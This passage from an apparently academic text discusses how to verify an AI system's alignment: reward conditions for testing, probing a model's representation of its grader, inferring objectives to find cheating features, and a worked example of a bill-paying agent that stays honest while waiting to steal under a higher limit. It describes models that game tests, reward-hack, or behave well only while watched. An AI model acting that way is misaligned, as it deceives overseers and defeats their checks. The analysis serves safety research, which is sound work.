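$$\text{OPT}(R')\subseteq\text{OPT}(R).$$

Many rewards satisfy this condition, and the tester doesn't need to know which one the robot has. If the robot is rational and both rewards are weighted sums of the same known features, the tester can verify alignment exactly by asking for the robot's weights, rewards or values, or for its preferences between trajectories. Asking only for actions isn't enough. For instance, a robot that is indifferent between a right and a wrong action might pick the right one in the test and the wrong one later.

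Brown and colleagues also prove that a tester who can design the environments may need only two to verify alignment across an infinite family of environments. The proof assumes that the robot is rational with respect to one reward, which lets the tester extrapolate to new situations. But a model that recognises the test, or gives the answer it thinks a grader wants, can pass and then act differently.

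Researchers can sometimes find a motive-like variable inside a model and show that it affects behaviour, even if the model never mentions it. Højmark and colleagues, citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, report that simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity could tell environments where cheating was easier from those where it was harder. Suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. To predict what a model will do when it has new options, researchers have to assume that the variable will keep the same meaning and effect.

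*IR³* (2026) infers a language model's objective from its behaviour, then looks for features linked to cheating in the inferred reward. This makes the inferred reward easier to inspect and repair. But the features come from a reconstruction of the model's objective, so they can be no better identified than the inferred reward.

Training history also helps, by making some goals more plausible than others before anyone looks at behaviour. The o3 results suggest, for example, that a model with more reinforcement learning and no safety training is more likely to follow its grader. Forecasting conduct from training history requires knowing how training generalises. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) studies a mixture of policies. Reinforcement learning should favour the policy that gets the most reward on the training tasks, regardless of what it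 would do on other tasks.

### Neither harm nor safety

The bill-paying agent's record fits $k=0$ as well as $k=0.05$, and the theorems give no reason to favour either. We can't infer that the agent won't steal from the fact that it never has, or that it will from the fact that we can't rule out that it wants to. More generally, the results don't imply that an AI system with a good record is likely to misuse a new power.

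A forecaster needs a prior over $k$ to give a probability of theft. Suppose the company plans to raise the limit from $100 to $1,000, where the agent steals if $k$ is above 0.01. A forecaster who thinks every value from 0 to 0.1 is equally likely puts the chance of theft at 90%. A second forecaster starts with even odds that $k$ is exactly 0, and otherwise considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After seeing the honest record at $100, the second forecaster puts the chance at 8%. If the agent is also honest at $1,000, that reassures only the second forecaster, whose estimate for $10,000 is 0.9%, while the first forecaster's is still 90%.

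The company can refuse access without predicting theft, because the possible loss is so large. It can also raise the limit in steps, lowering the ceiling on $k$ each time the agent pays correctly. But that ceiling assumes the agent considers only the present payment. Suppose the agent has a discount factor of 0.9, expects the $1 million limit ten payments from now, and would lose its access if it stole before then. The future opportunity is worth about 349,000$k$ today, and stealing now is worth 100$k$. The agent would pay correctly for now whatever the value of $k$, so its honesty at $100 would put no ceiling on $k$.
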